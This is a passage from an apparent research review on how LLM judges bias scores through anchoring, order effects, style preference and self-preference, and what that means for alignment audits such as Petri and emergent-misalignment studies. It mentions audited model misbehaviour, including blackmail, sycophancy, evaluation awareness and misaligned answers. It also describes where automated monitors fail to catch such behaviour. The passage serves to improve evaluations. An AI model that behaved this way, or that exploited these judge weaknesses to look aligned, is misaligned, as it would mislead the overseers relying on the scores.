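| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −.009 | +4.2 |

The score changes were statistically significant for the first seven judges. More capable judges were not reliably less affected, since the two largest drops came from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

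The anchor here was an earlier score of the same work, not a score for another trait. An earlier score is normally some evidence of quality, and the judges couldn't know that this one was random, so giving it weight wasn't unreasonable. The experiment is good evidence that judges don't ignore scores they can see, but only indirect evidence that a score for honesty would influence a score for helpfulness. Since every prior score was a fail, the drop may also come from learning that an earlier attempt had failed rather than from the number itself.

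For halo effects, whether a higher anchor produces a higher score matters more than the average drop, and the results on this conflict. On one creative writing task, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 5.00 to 4.36, but an anchor of 3.9 had almost the same effect as an anchor of 1.0. A drop like that would lower every score equally and so create no correlation. On a summarization task, however, each extra point on the anchor raised GPT-4.1's score by .267.

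Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two remedies on the summarization task. They either told the judge to analyze each criterion step by step before scoring or warned it to disregard prior scores and revision data.

| Added instruction | Change in average score when the judge saw a prior score | Rise in score per point of anchor |
|---|---|---|
| None | −.429 | .267 |
| Reason step by step | −.633 | .506 |
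| Disregard prior scores | −.457 | −.007 |

Neither the warning nor the instruction to reason step by step reduced the total effect. The warning did remove the dependence on the anchor's value, which is the part of the effect that could link two traits, but step-by-step reasoning nearly doubled that dependence. The test covered only one judge on one task, so it weakly supports using such a warning in joint scoring.

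The warning also helped in a test on real data, where GPT-4.1 sorted marketing campaign messages into three compliance categories. On 219 messages that an earlier classifier had labeled correctly, showing GPT-4.1 a wrong label lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, its accuracy was 74.4% whether or not it saw the wrong label.

### Earlier verdicts on other items

To save money, some evaluators have the judge assess many items in one conversation, where it can see its verdicts on earlier items. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested how this affects yes-or-no verdicts. Twelve models decided whether code was ready for production, whether a forum comment was appropriate or whether a meal was healthy. They judged each item both in a fresh conversation and after 5 to 50 verdicts on other items. Those earlier verdicts were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly mixed.

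A history of earlier verdicts changed the majority verdict in 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because the models were not perfectly consistent in fresh conversations. The effect was about twice as large on items where the model's verdicts varied in fresh conversations. Five earlier verdicts had about the same effect as fifty. For two models, Temkit also replaced the earlier verdicts with factual questions and answers, such as the capital of France, and the shift became much smaller, so the length of the history alone is not the main cause.

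The direction of the effect is less clear. Temkit reports an average shift of about five percentage points and interprets it as a pull toward the verdicts in the history, combined with a general drift toward "no". The paper's own figures don't fit that interpretation well. Its bias score is positive when a history makes its most common verdict more likely, but the score was −.113 after histories of mostly "no", which by that definition means "no" became 11.3 points less likely. After histories of mostly "yes", "yes" became 5.3 points more likely. A separate check of word probabilities in two small models also found that "yes" became more likely after either kind of history. There is decent evidence that a history changes verdicts, but it doesn't establish that judges copy their earlier verdicts.

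Because these earlier verdicts concern other items, they don't link two traits of the same transcript. They could still create a correlation between model variants. If a researcher puts all of one variant's transcripts in one conversation and all of another's in a second, any drift within a conversation will affect every score for that variant. Temkit's main recommendation, a fresh conversation for each item, prevents this. The fallback is to alternate items likely to get a "yes" with items likely to get a "no", but an overall shift remained in Temkit's test of this method.

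### The order of criteria and score levels

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* tested whether the order of criteria affects scores, using six open-weight judges. Each judge scored all the criteria jointly, six for stories and four for summaries. The researchers rotated the list so that each criterion appeared equally often in every position. A criterion's position affected its score in 58 of the 60 combinations of judge and criterion.

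The gap between a criterion's best and worst positions in the order averaged .21 to .53 points on a 5-point scale, depending on the judge and the texts. The largest gap was .80 points, for Qwen3.5-9B on the summaries. Picking these positions after seeing the results exaggerates the gaps a little, but .80 is still large on a scale with only four points between top and bottom.

These gaps may arise because the judge scores more generously at certain places in the list, or because it responds to the scores it has already written, which also change when a criterion moves. The study doesn't separate these explanations, but one result suggests that a fixed bonus for each place isn't the only cause. Averaging over different orders improved agreement with human scores in 6 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, by up to .090, compared with repeating one order the same number of times. A fixed bonus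 can't explain this, since adding the same amount to every text's score leaves the correlation with human scores unchanged. The order must have affected some texts more than others. Earlier scores could cause this, as could random variation that differs between orders and averages out.

The order of the score levels within a criterion also affects scores. A rubric that describes what earns a 1, a 2 and so on works like a multiple-choice question, and judges choose some places in the list more often than others. In a test that rotated the levels, a judge unaffected by order would have chosen each place 20% of the time. On summaries, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters chose the last place 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-20B chose the first place 27.8% of the time. Telling judges to ignore the order made almost no difference, but adding worked reference points for both ends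 of the scale reduced the bias by about a third.

When the score levels are listed in the usual ascending order, a judge biased toward the last position scores leniently. This mostly raises all its scores, so it is more a severity problem than a halo effect, but it can still change which answer wins. When the researchers ranked four candidate answers to the same prompt, rotating the levels instead of fixing their order changed the top answer for 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset.

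An earlier study, *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025), compared ascending, descending and random orders of score levels with five judges and found smaller effects on accuracy. On one benchmark, GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores was .569 with ascending levels, .585 with descending levels and .596 with random ones. The smallest judge, Qwen3-8B, was less stable. On another benchmark, its correlation with GPT-4.1's scores was .664, .550 and .514 for the same three orders. That benchmark has only 320 answers, and GPT-4.1's scores are an imperfect standard.

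Li and colleagues found a stronger effect when they added a sample answer labeled with its score. If the label was between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen judges tended to give a similar score to the answer they were judging. This setup is closer to joint scoring than Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment in one respect, because the visible score did not belong to the work under review. But the sample also showed the judge what an answer with that score looked like, so the number may not have been the only influence.

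### The order of two answers

To measure position effects in comparisons, researchers show the judge each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders. They then check whether the judge picks the same answer both times, which means its preference doesn't depend on order, or contradicts itself by picking the same position both times.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measured position bias in 21 judges, the newest released in March 2026. They defined the bias as how far the first answer's share of wins departs from one half. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, it was .002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, .004 for Claude Opus 4.6, .038 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and .083 for GPT-5.4. The most biased judge, Qwen 3 8B, reached .192, so the answer in one position won about 69% of the time. Qwen 3 8B was also the most repeatable judge, with a test–retest reliability of .992, and repeating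 the same prompt would not have revealed its bias.

A judge with a position bias of 0 can still be affected by order, because it may wrongly favor the first answer on some pairs and the second on equally many others. This effect shows up in the share of verdicts that change when the two answers are swapped. Across the 16 judges for which it was measured, the median share was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on the harder set. Norman and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning of several judges, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so those judges may behave differently in ordinary use.

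Position matters much more when the answers are close in quality. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare length-matched summaries of the same news article. When the judges had to choose a winner, swapping the order of the summaries reversed 24% of verdicts for GPT-OSS-120B, the lowest rate of the four, and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1, the highest.

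The position a judge favored depended on the layout of the prompt. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge more often favored the summary next to the article. With the article at the top, DeepSeek-V3.1 stuck with the first position 52 times as often as with the second. With the article at the bottom, it stuck with the second position 3.6 times as often as with the first. Researchers therefore can't measure a judge's position bias with one prompt and subtract it from results obtained with another.

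The direction and size of position bias also vary between judges and tasks. *BayesJudge* (2026) swapped the order of paired *SummEval* summaries and found that Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same position in both orders for 795 pairs, with the second position chosen in 794 of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did this for only 106 pairs, and chose the second position in 68. On MT-Bench, however, Norman and colleagues measured a modest position bias of .041 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

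Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges choose by position when they can't tell the summaries apart. The results support this only in part, because the pairs whose verdicts reversed with the order were barely more similar than the others. Still, letting the judge call a pair equal and asking it to reflect on each criterion reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. Some of that reduction comes from judges calling a pair equal in both orders, which is the right verdict if neither summary is better. Order also mattered little in the earlier tests of safety judges when the answers were nearly identical and the judge could call a tie.

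### What swapping and shuffling can fix

Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts works well against position bias. If the judge picks the second answer both times, each answer gets one win and the result is a tie. This removes the advantage of a favored position from both the win rates and the correlation between traits. Averaging can't recover which answer is better when the verdict changes with the order, so a judge that does this on half the pairs will produce many ties. Swapping also doesn't remove a halo effect. If a judge favors the more polished answer when scoring honesty, that answer will win on honesty in both orders.

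Shuffling the criteria similarly evens out any bonus a criterion gets from its position, and simple shuffling is enough. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, scores from random orders agreed with human scores nearly as well as scores from exactly balanced orders. Among the judges that benefited from varying the order of the score levels, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten gave.

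But shuffling doesn't make the scores independent of one another. In the earlier worked example, where honesty, H, and helpfulness, P, are independent with variance 1, the scores correlated at .6 when the judge scored helpfulness first and three-quarters of that score carried over to honesty. Now suppose the researcher has the judge score everything in both orders and averages the results. Honesty pulls helpfulness in half of the replies, and helpfulness pulls honesty in the other half:

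honesty score = H + 0.375P

helpfulness score = P + 0.375H

The covariance is 0.375 + 0.375 = 0.75 and each variance is 1 + 0.375² = 1.14, so the correlation is .66, slightly higher than before. A bonus for coming first cancels because it is the same for every text. The effect of an earlier score remains because it raises the next score for good texts and lowers it for bad ones, whichever criterion comes first.

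A researcher who uses both orders can measure the pull by taking the honesty score from replies where honesty came first and the helpfulness score from replies where helpfulness came first. Neither score followed the other, so in this example their correlation is 0. With a real judge, any remaining correlation would have to come from the traits themselves, overlapping definitions or an impression formed before scoring. Keeping only the first score from each reply would also remove the pull from the final results, but it requires as many calls as scoring each trait separately.

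## Judges' preferences for particular styles and model families

A judge that favors a certain style can make traits look correlated even if it doesn't confuse one trait with another. Fine-tuning can change how a model writes as well as how it behaves. If some variants write more warmly than others, and the judge gives warm answers slightly higher scores on everything, the honesty and helpfulness scores will both rise with warmth.

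### How a taste for warmth links two traits

Suppose two variants of a model both deserve 3.5 out of 5 for honesty and for helpfulness, but one is warm and the other is curt. The judge adds 0.4 points to the honesty score of a warm answer and subtracts 0.4 from that of a curt one. It adjusts the helpfulness score in the same way, but by 0.6 points.

| Variant | Deserved score on both traits | Honesty score | Helpfulness score |
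|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 3.5 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Curt | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.9 |

A researcher who sees only the last two columns would conclude that the training that made the second variant curt also made it less honest and less helpful.

With more variants, the size of the spurious correlation depends on how much they differ in tone relative to the traits being scored. Suppose honesty, helpfulness and warmth vary independently, and warmth has a standard deviation of 1 on a scale where warm is +1 and curt is −1. If honesty and helpfulness each have a standard deviation of 1 point, their scores correlate at .19. If each has a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, the same judge's scores correlate at .72. Variants of a single model may well be closer to the second case, since they share most of their training.

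Unlike a general impression, a style preference can also produce negative correlations. If the judge takes half a point off a third trait, rigor, for each unit of warmth, the honesty and rigor scores in the second case correlate at −.69. A style preference is also easy to miss in an experiment. The researcher has to change the answer's tone to detect it, because making the answer less honest in the same tone would leave its helpfulness score unchanged and show no spillover.

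A judge's severity, like a fixed bonus for a criterion's position, shifts all the variants' scores equally and doesn't change the correlations between traits unless scores pile up at one end of the scale. Severity creates a correlation only when it differs between variants, for example because two judges divided the work. If each judge scores half of the variants, and one scores both traits half a point lower than the other, two otherwise uncorrelated traits with standard deviations of 0.3 will correlate at .41, even if style affects neither judge's scores.

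### What different judges reward

In *JudgeProfile*, the largest study of judges' preferences, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets and had 21 judges choose the better answer in each pair. In separate calls, the judges chose which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, including verbosity, empathy, factual accuracy and harmfulness. The researchers asked each attribute question twice, swapping the order of the answers, and counted a choice only if the judge picked the same answer both times.

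For each judge, Cao and colleagues then fitted the equation

probability of preferring answer A = σ(*b* + *w*₁*d*₁ + … + *w*₈₇*d*₈₇)

Here *d* is +1 if the judge found more of an attribute in answer A, −1 if it found more in answer B, and 0 if it made no consistent choice. The function σ turns the sum into a probability. Each weight *w* measures how strongly its attribute predicts the judge's overall preference, and *b* is a constant.

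Each judge's weights were stable when fitted on separate halves of the data, with a reliability of .91 to .99. The weights differed considerably between judges, with an average correlation of .61. (These figures leave out two small judges with severe position bias.) Giving every judge the majority's attribute readings lowered the average correlation slightly, to .575. The judges therefore seem to differ in how they weight attributes, and not only in how they read them. Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) gave empathy more weight than a correct final answer, while the newer Gemma 4 (31 billion) gave following instructions more weight than correctness. Mistral Small's largest positive weight was on formatting. The weight on harmfulness varied between judges about five times as much as estimation noise would explain.

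Two research groups that score the same variants with different judges could therefore find different correlations between traits. This is an inference, because the weights predict overall preference, not scores for individual traits. A judge that rewards empathy overall might still ignore it when scoring honesty.

The attribute choices provide more direct evidence about halo. If they simply followed the judge's overall preference, two judges that preferred different answers would also disagree about the attributes. Cao and colleagues found that such judges still agreed on 85.9% of attribute choices, compared with 91.9% when they preferred the same answer. But the average hides large differences between attributes, as these figures for all 21 judges show:

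| Attribute | Agreement when judges prefer the same answer | Agreement when they prefer different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| Harmfulness | 92.2% | 91.5% |
| Sycophancy | 83.1% | 84.0% |
| Respectfulness | 89.3% | 72.2% |
| Fluency | 85.6% | 71.3% |
| Factual accuracy | 86.9% | 64.2% |

Something other than a halo could explain the drop for factual accuracy, since a judge that thinks an answer is accurate has good reason to prefer it. Respectfulness and fluency should decide fewer comparisons, so a halo is a more plausible explanation for their drops. The results for harmfulness and sycophancy are encouraging for alignment research, but they come from clear cases. When two judges preferred different answers, both made a consistent choice on harmfulness only 5% of the time. The high average agreement also depends on counting only cases where both judges were consistent.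 When each attribute was judged only once, judges agreed on attributes no more often than on which answer was better.

### Predictable text

Judges' preference for familiar phrasing may come from how language models work. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so familiar phrasing has low perplexity. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* found that GPT-4 favored low-perplexity summaries more than human experts did. Summaries that GPT-4 scored 5 for coherence had an average perplexity of 5.3, and those it scored 2 averaged 8.2. Summaries that the experts scored 5 averaged 6.4, and those they scored 2 averaged 6.8.

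Scores for consistency, fluency and relevance showed the same pattern, although for fluency GPT-4 differed little from the experts.

Some of the preference for predictable writing may be deserved, because such writing is often clearer. But in the same study, GPT-4 also gave higher scores to summaries of more predictable articles, and a summary shouldn't get credit for the phrasing of the article it summarizes. For coherence, the average perplexity of the article fell from 8.3 for summaries GPT-4 scored 2 to 6.5 for those it scored 5, while it stayed at about 7.7 across the experts' scores.

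### Judges that favor their own answers

A judge should find its own writing, and that of related models, especially predictable. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, reported that judges preferred their own news summaries and that this preference correlated with how well they recognized them. However, a judge is right to prefer its own summaries if they are better than its rivals'.

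Later studies control for answer quality in different ways. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) uses tasks with checkable answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own answers with outside "gold" judgments, and *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) has judges compare answers of equal quality.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that even these controls can mislead. A judge that got a question wrong may be unable to tell which answer is right, and may vote for its own by chance. They took cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and measured the probability that the judge chose it anyway. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the rival's, and measured again. They count only the difference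 between the two probabilities as self-preference.

Across 37,448 comparisons that reproduced four earlier studies, this control removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference. On the two sets of news summaries from the 2024 study, the preference reversed, and GPT-4 was 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's inferior summary. But Qwen2.5-72B still favored its own wrong answers by 10 to 20 points on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. If some of the replacement answers came from a judge's own family, the control would also have subtracted any preference for other models in that family.

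In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges favor answers from their own model family, using models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families. They compared different judges' support for the same family's answers. Qwen judges gave Qwen answers 62.0% support, while the other judges gave them 54.4%, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. The difference was also 7.6 points for Yi, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. Comparing a judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other answers mostly measures how good the family's answers are. By that method, Qwen judges had a bias of 16.0 points and Yi judges had none.

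Familiarity may explain much of judges' preference for their own model family. A judge assigned about twice the probability per word fragment to text from its own family as to other text, and adding this measure to the statistical model reduced the family effect by 61%. This is only an association, because whatever makes text predictable to a judge might also make it better by that judge's standards. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* that self-preference was more closely related to self-recognition and answer length than to perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is to a model.

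### Self-preference in newer judges

Newer judges also favor their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing doctors. The same models then scored the unlabeled answers on five criteria and ranked them. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges ranked it. In simulated consultations with patients, the difference was about half as large.

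These are the results for six of the eight judges on the doctors' questions:

| Judge | Places higher than other judges ranked the same answer | Difference from other judges' average score (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.00 |

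GPT-5.6 Terra shows why severity and preference need separate measurements. It scored its own answers three-quarters of a point lower than other judges did, but ranked them more than two places higher. Terra probably scores all models strictly, and itself a little less so. Severity doesn't affect a ranking, and only the preference that the ranking reveals could link traits across models.

Showing the judges which model wrote each answer made almost no difference, so the preference seems to come from the text. Something other than style could explain it, because a judge also tends to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Ansari and colleagues had not completed their blinded review by physicians, so a judge may also have sometimes been right about its own answer when the other judges were wrong.

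Length is a more general stylistic cue in the same data. Judges ranked answers that were twice as long 1.31 places higher on average and gave them 0.59 more points per criterion, after adjustment for which model wrote them. Longer answers can deserve higher scores for completeness, but the average across criteria also includes accuracy and ease of verification.

Pombal and colleagues found self-preference even where a program could check every criterion. They had judges decide whether code would pass particular tests. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time, but when code failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark it as passing if the code was its own rather than an unrelated model's. When problems were grouped by difficulty, the ratio stayed above 7 in most groups. Again, this may be more because GPT-5 misses its own errors than because it prefers its own code.

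HealthBench has no answer key, so the study compared each judge with a majority vote of five large judges, which included the judge's own vote if it was one of the five. The study also subtracted each judge's average leniency to correct for differences in severity. GPT-5 gave itself a bonus of 4.6 points out of 100. Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9, but six other judges also overrated it by 3 to 5 points, so part of that bonus isn't self-preference. The two Llama 4 judges showed no clear preference for themselves.

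The bonus was also larger for communication and emergency referrals than for accuracy, and larger for criteria that describe faults than for those that describe merits. Many alignment criteria describe faults, such as deceiving the user. Scoring one criterion at a time produced slightly more self-preference than scoring all of them together, so separate scoring is unlikely to remove it.

The family bonus affects comparisons between fine-tuned variants only if it differs between them. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a Qwen model and uses a Qwen judge. A variant that still writes like the original may get most of the bonus on every trait, while one that writes very differently may lose it on every trait. The trait scores would then rise and fall together across variants. None of these studies tested this, but the possibility is a good reason to use a judge from another family.

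### Judges that keep their own definitions

A narrow definition of a trait should limit the influence of style if the judge applies it. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested whether 13 judges follow changed safety policies when classifying user requests. One policy made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. The other made every mention of a sensitive topic unsafe, including a request for self-harm resources.

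On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the new policies required changing more than 15% of verdicts, but the judges changed about 5%. Removing the original policy from the prompt hardly affected their accuracy, which suggests that they had been relying on a definition of safety learned in training. A standard benchmark wouldn't reveal this, because its definition usually matches the learned one.

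The judges could understand the policies. When Alloula and colleagues kept the same rules but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "class 1" and "class 2", the judges changed their verdicts more than twice as often. Most judges could also apply an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. However, the Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya misjudged 15% to 45% of the requests that were dangerous in the ordinary sense, which this policy counted as safe.

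Honesty scores may have the same problem. A researcher might define honesty as making no claim that the model believes to be false, and tell the judge to ignore everything else. If the judge's usual idea of an honest model also includes being considerate and harmless, it could give a frank but violent answer a low honesty score, even though the researcher's definitions of honesty and harmlessness don't overlap. Alloula and colleagues tested only safety, so this is an extrapolation, but it fits the earlier finding that judges often kept their verdict when a criterion was reversed.

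A simple check is to score the same transcripts with the definition, without it, and with a version that should change some of the scores. If the scores barely change, the definition has little effect. Agreement with human labels can't replace this check, because the judges that best followed changed policies were not reliably the most accurate. Replacing "honesty" with a neutral label might help, as it did for safety. But Hu and colleagues found that older judges fell back on a general sense of quality when the criterion was blank, so a neutral label needs a full definition.

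### When style is part of the trait

Tone sometimes matters to the trait being scored. A warm reply may be more helpful to a grieving person, an answer that admits doubt may be more honest than a confident one, and a curt answer may leave out a warning the user needs. The judge is then right to change its score, and if the same stylistic feature does affect two traits, the correlation between them is real.

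Whether a judge's preference counts as an error therefore depends on the standard used. In the data from Cao and colleagues, the more verbose answer matched the preferred answer 79% of the time in Nectar, a dataset labeled by AI preferences, but only 27% of the time in a dataset with benchmark labels. A judge that prefers verbose answers would look accurate on Nectar but not on the benchmark-labeled dataset.

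To test whether tone affects a judge's score for a particular trait, a researcher can rewrite answers in a warm and a curt tone while keeping every claim, caveat and piece of advice. If the definition of honesty covers only what the answer claims, the honesty score should not change. The helpfulness score may change, and people similar to the intended users can say whether it should.

This test shows how the judge responds to tone, but it can't show whether fine-tuning changed only tone. A variant trained to be warm may also start agreeing with users' false beliefs to please them. Warmth and honesty would then be negatively correlated in the variants themselves, and adjusting the honesty scores for warmth could hide a real loss of honesty.

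## How alignment evaluations score traits today

In Petri, the tool behind some of the scenarios in Petrova and Burden's benchmark, the judge gives dozens of scores in one reply. Studies of emergent misalignment usually collect only two scores, in separate calls, and use one of them to decide which answers to include in the analysis. A halo effect could distort the results of both designs.

### Petri's judge

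In 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an automated auditing tool, after using similar tools for the system cards of Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which report on the models' abilities and risks. A researcher writes a short instruction, for example to play a user at the start of a manic episode and see whether the model encourages the user's plans. An auditor model invents the details, writes the system prompt, plays the user and makes up the results of any tool calls. It can rewind the conversation and try something else. At the end, a judge reads every branch and scores the model under test.

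According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documentation, the current version of Petri has 38 built-in criteria, each scored from 1 to 10. The judge scores them jointly. The *Scorers* page of the original documentation describes a single prompt template with one slot for the text of all the criteria and another for the list of scores. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* that the default judge scores everything in one call. An early score could therefore influence more than thirty later ones.

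Some of the criteria overlap by definition. Petri's *Scorer* page lists 36 original criteria and begins with three broad ones: whether the model does something "concretely concerning or dangerous", something that "warrants attention for any reason", or something disappointing. A model that blackmails its user should score high on all three and on the separate blackmail criterion. Even a perfect judge's scores would therefore correlate, and a factor analysis would probably find a general factor of misbehavior. If the prompt keeps this order, the judge also commits to a general verdict before it scores deception or sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users to please them).

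Scores on narrow criteria are probably less affected by a halo effect. A transcript usually makes clear whether the model leaked a document or threatened someone, and if it did neither, the correct score is 1. Sycophancy and self-serving bias require more interpretation, so the judge can rely more on a general impression.

According to Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results*, the judge has to justify every score above 1 and cite the messages that support it. If the judge raises a deception score because of a threat, a reader can look up the cited message and see that it contains no false statement. A halo effect is harder to catch when a pleasant manner leads the judge to give a deceptive answer a 1, because there is no justification to check.

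The same guide advises researchers to compare scores between runs instead of reading them as absolute values. Comparing runs cancels out the effect of the judge's severity, but not a halo effect, because a halo effect depends on how each model behaves.

Even a weak halo effect could matter, because average scores are often very low. In Anthropic's first published test, which used 111 instructions, models' average sycophancy ran from about .007 to .038 on a scale from 0 to 1. If Anthropic converted the scores as Ahlqvist and colleagues do, by subtracting 1 and dividing by 9, one extra point from the judge on one conversation would raise a model's average by about .001. An extra point on 31 of the 111 conversations would then equal the gap between the least and most sycophantic models. A halo effect can't explain all the differences, though, because Claude Opus 3 was one of the two worst models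 for sycophancy but not one of the four worst for misaligned behavior overall.

### Scoring evaluation awareness alone

Ahlqvist and colleagues wanted to measure how often models say they suspect a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. They compared Petri's default judge with one that uses the same definition but scores a single criterion per call. One of the researchers also rated 65 transcripts for comparison.

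| Judge | Criteria per call | Rank correlation with human ratings | Average difference from human ratings (1–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | All | .763 | −1.02 |
| Claude Opus 5 | One | .815 | −0.15 |
| GPT-5.4 | All | .162 | −2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | One | .247 | −1.94 |

Both judges did better when they scored one criterion per call, although GPT-5.4 was poor either way. The clearest result is that Opus 5 stopped scoring a full point too low. The gains in correlation are small for a sample of 65 transcripts, and the human ratings were not fully independent because the rater could see the judges' anonymized scores and reasons.

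Ahlqvist and colleagues suspect that scoring about forty criteria at once dilutes the judge's attention. A halo effect could also lower the scores for evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well throughout a conversation, the judge gives it a long run of 1s and may continue with a 1 for evaluation awareness. If this happens, the evaluation-awareness scores should be furthest below the human ratings where the other scores are lowest, but the study doesn't report this comparison.

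The researchers kept all the other criteria in the prompt when the judge scored "concerning", because they treat it as a summary of the scores for specific kinds of misbehavior. That choice is sensible, but it means that "concerning" is not a separate trait, so studies of how traits correlate should leave it out.

One paper averaged the scores of two judges, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It describes averaging several judges as a practice in system cards and cites the card for Claude Opus 4.7. Averaging reduces the effect of an impression that only one judge has, but not of one that both share.

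An average can also hide disagreement between judges. One criterion is whether the model wrongly put the user's instructions above its system prompt. In one set of conversations with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a score of 5 or more on this criterion 17 times, while Opus 5 never gave more than 4. Opus 5 typically rated the model's behavior in the disputed conversations as admirable. Perhaps this good impression led it to overlook broken rules, especially since it was scoring a model from its own family. But GPT-5.6 Sol may have been too strict, and the study doesn't establish which judge was right.

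Other results in the study suggest that joint scoring still distinguishes between kinds of misbehavior. When the researchers made the test conversations more realistic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with requests that only looked legitimate. Conversations scoring 5 or more on a criterion for this kind of behavior rose from 4 to 19. Scores for drastic acts, such as reporting an employer to a regulator, stayed about the same. An overwhelming halo effect would have raised both sets of scores. However, a weaker one could still be present, and the researchers grouped the criteria after seeing which scores had changed.

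### When a coherence score decides which answers count

Studies of emergent misalignment usually have a simpler design. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) follows the protocol of earlier work. A fine-tuned model answers eight open-ended questions, including one about what it would do as a world leader, 50 times each. GPT-4o scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same thresholds with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

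Saxena averages the numbers the judge could have written, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using only the one it writes. In practice this requires a separate prompt for each trait, but a shocking answer from the evaluated model could still lower both scores.

Fine-tuning can damage a model so badly that it writes nonsense, which a judge might mistake for misalignment. The coherence threshold is meant to exclude such answers. But if the judge also gives low coherence scores to readable but alarming answers, the threshold removes the answers that the study is trying to count.

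Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them misaligned. In both groups, coherence scores follow a normal distribution with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 15. About 9% of the answers score below 50, which leaves 182 misaligned answers and 727 aligned ones, so the misalignment rate among coherent answers is 20%. Now suppose the judge takes points off the coherence of every misaligned answer:

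| Points taken off coherence | Misaligned answers kept | Reported misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 182 | 20.0% |
| 15 | 126 | 14.8% |
| 30 | 50 | 6.5% |

Dividing by all 1,000 answers instead of only the coherent ones doesn't solve the problem, since the rates would then be 18.2%, 12.6% and 5.0%.

This bias can reverse a comparison between variants. For example, one variant might give 200 answers with mildly bad advice and another might give 200 answers that threaten murder. If the judge takes no points off the bad advice and 30 off the threats, the variant that threatens murder will appear misaligned only a third as often.

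The effect could also work in the opposite direction and make the reported misalignment rate too high. A rambling answer that deserves an alignment score of 35 and a coherence score of 55 might get only 25 for alignment because it is hard to follow, and it would then count as misaligned.

No one appears to have measured either effect for the judges in these studies. The risk is plausible because factual contradictions lowered fluency scores so much in Hu and colleagues' experiment. Researchers could check for it by reporting how many discarded answers have alignment scores below 30 and having people read a sample of those. If most of the sample is readable, the reported misalignment rate is probably too low.

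Answer length may also distort a judge's scores. Rao and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice and found that 40 examples of safe advice seemed to realign it. It then stayed aligned even after further training on risky advice. But the safe answers in the training data were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. They may be right to attribute the original result to the training data, but the judge may have contributed as well, because a model trained on long answers probably writes longer ones and judges often favor length.

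### What agreement between judges can show

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* does not use the coherence threshold. Its judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, gives each completion one overall alignment score from 0 to 10. The eight dimensions in the study are categories of prompts, so the average score for deception prompts measures overall alignment on those prompts, not honesty specifically.

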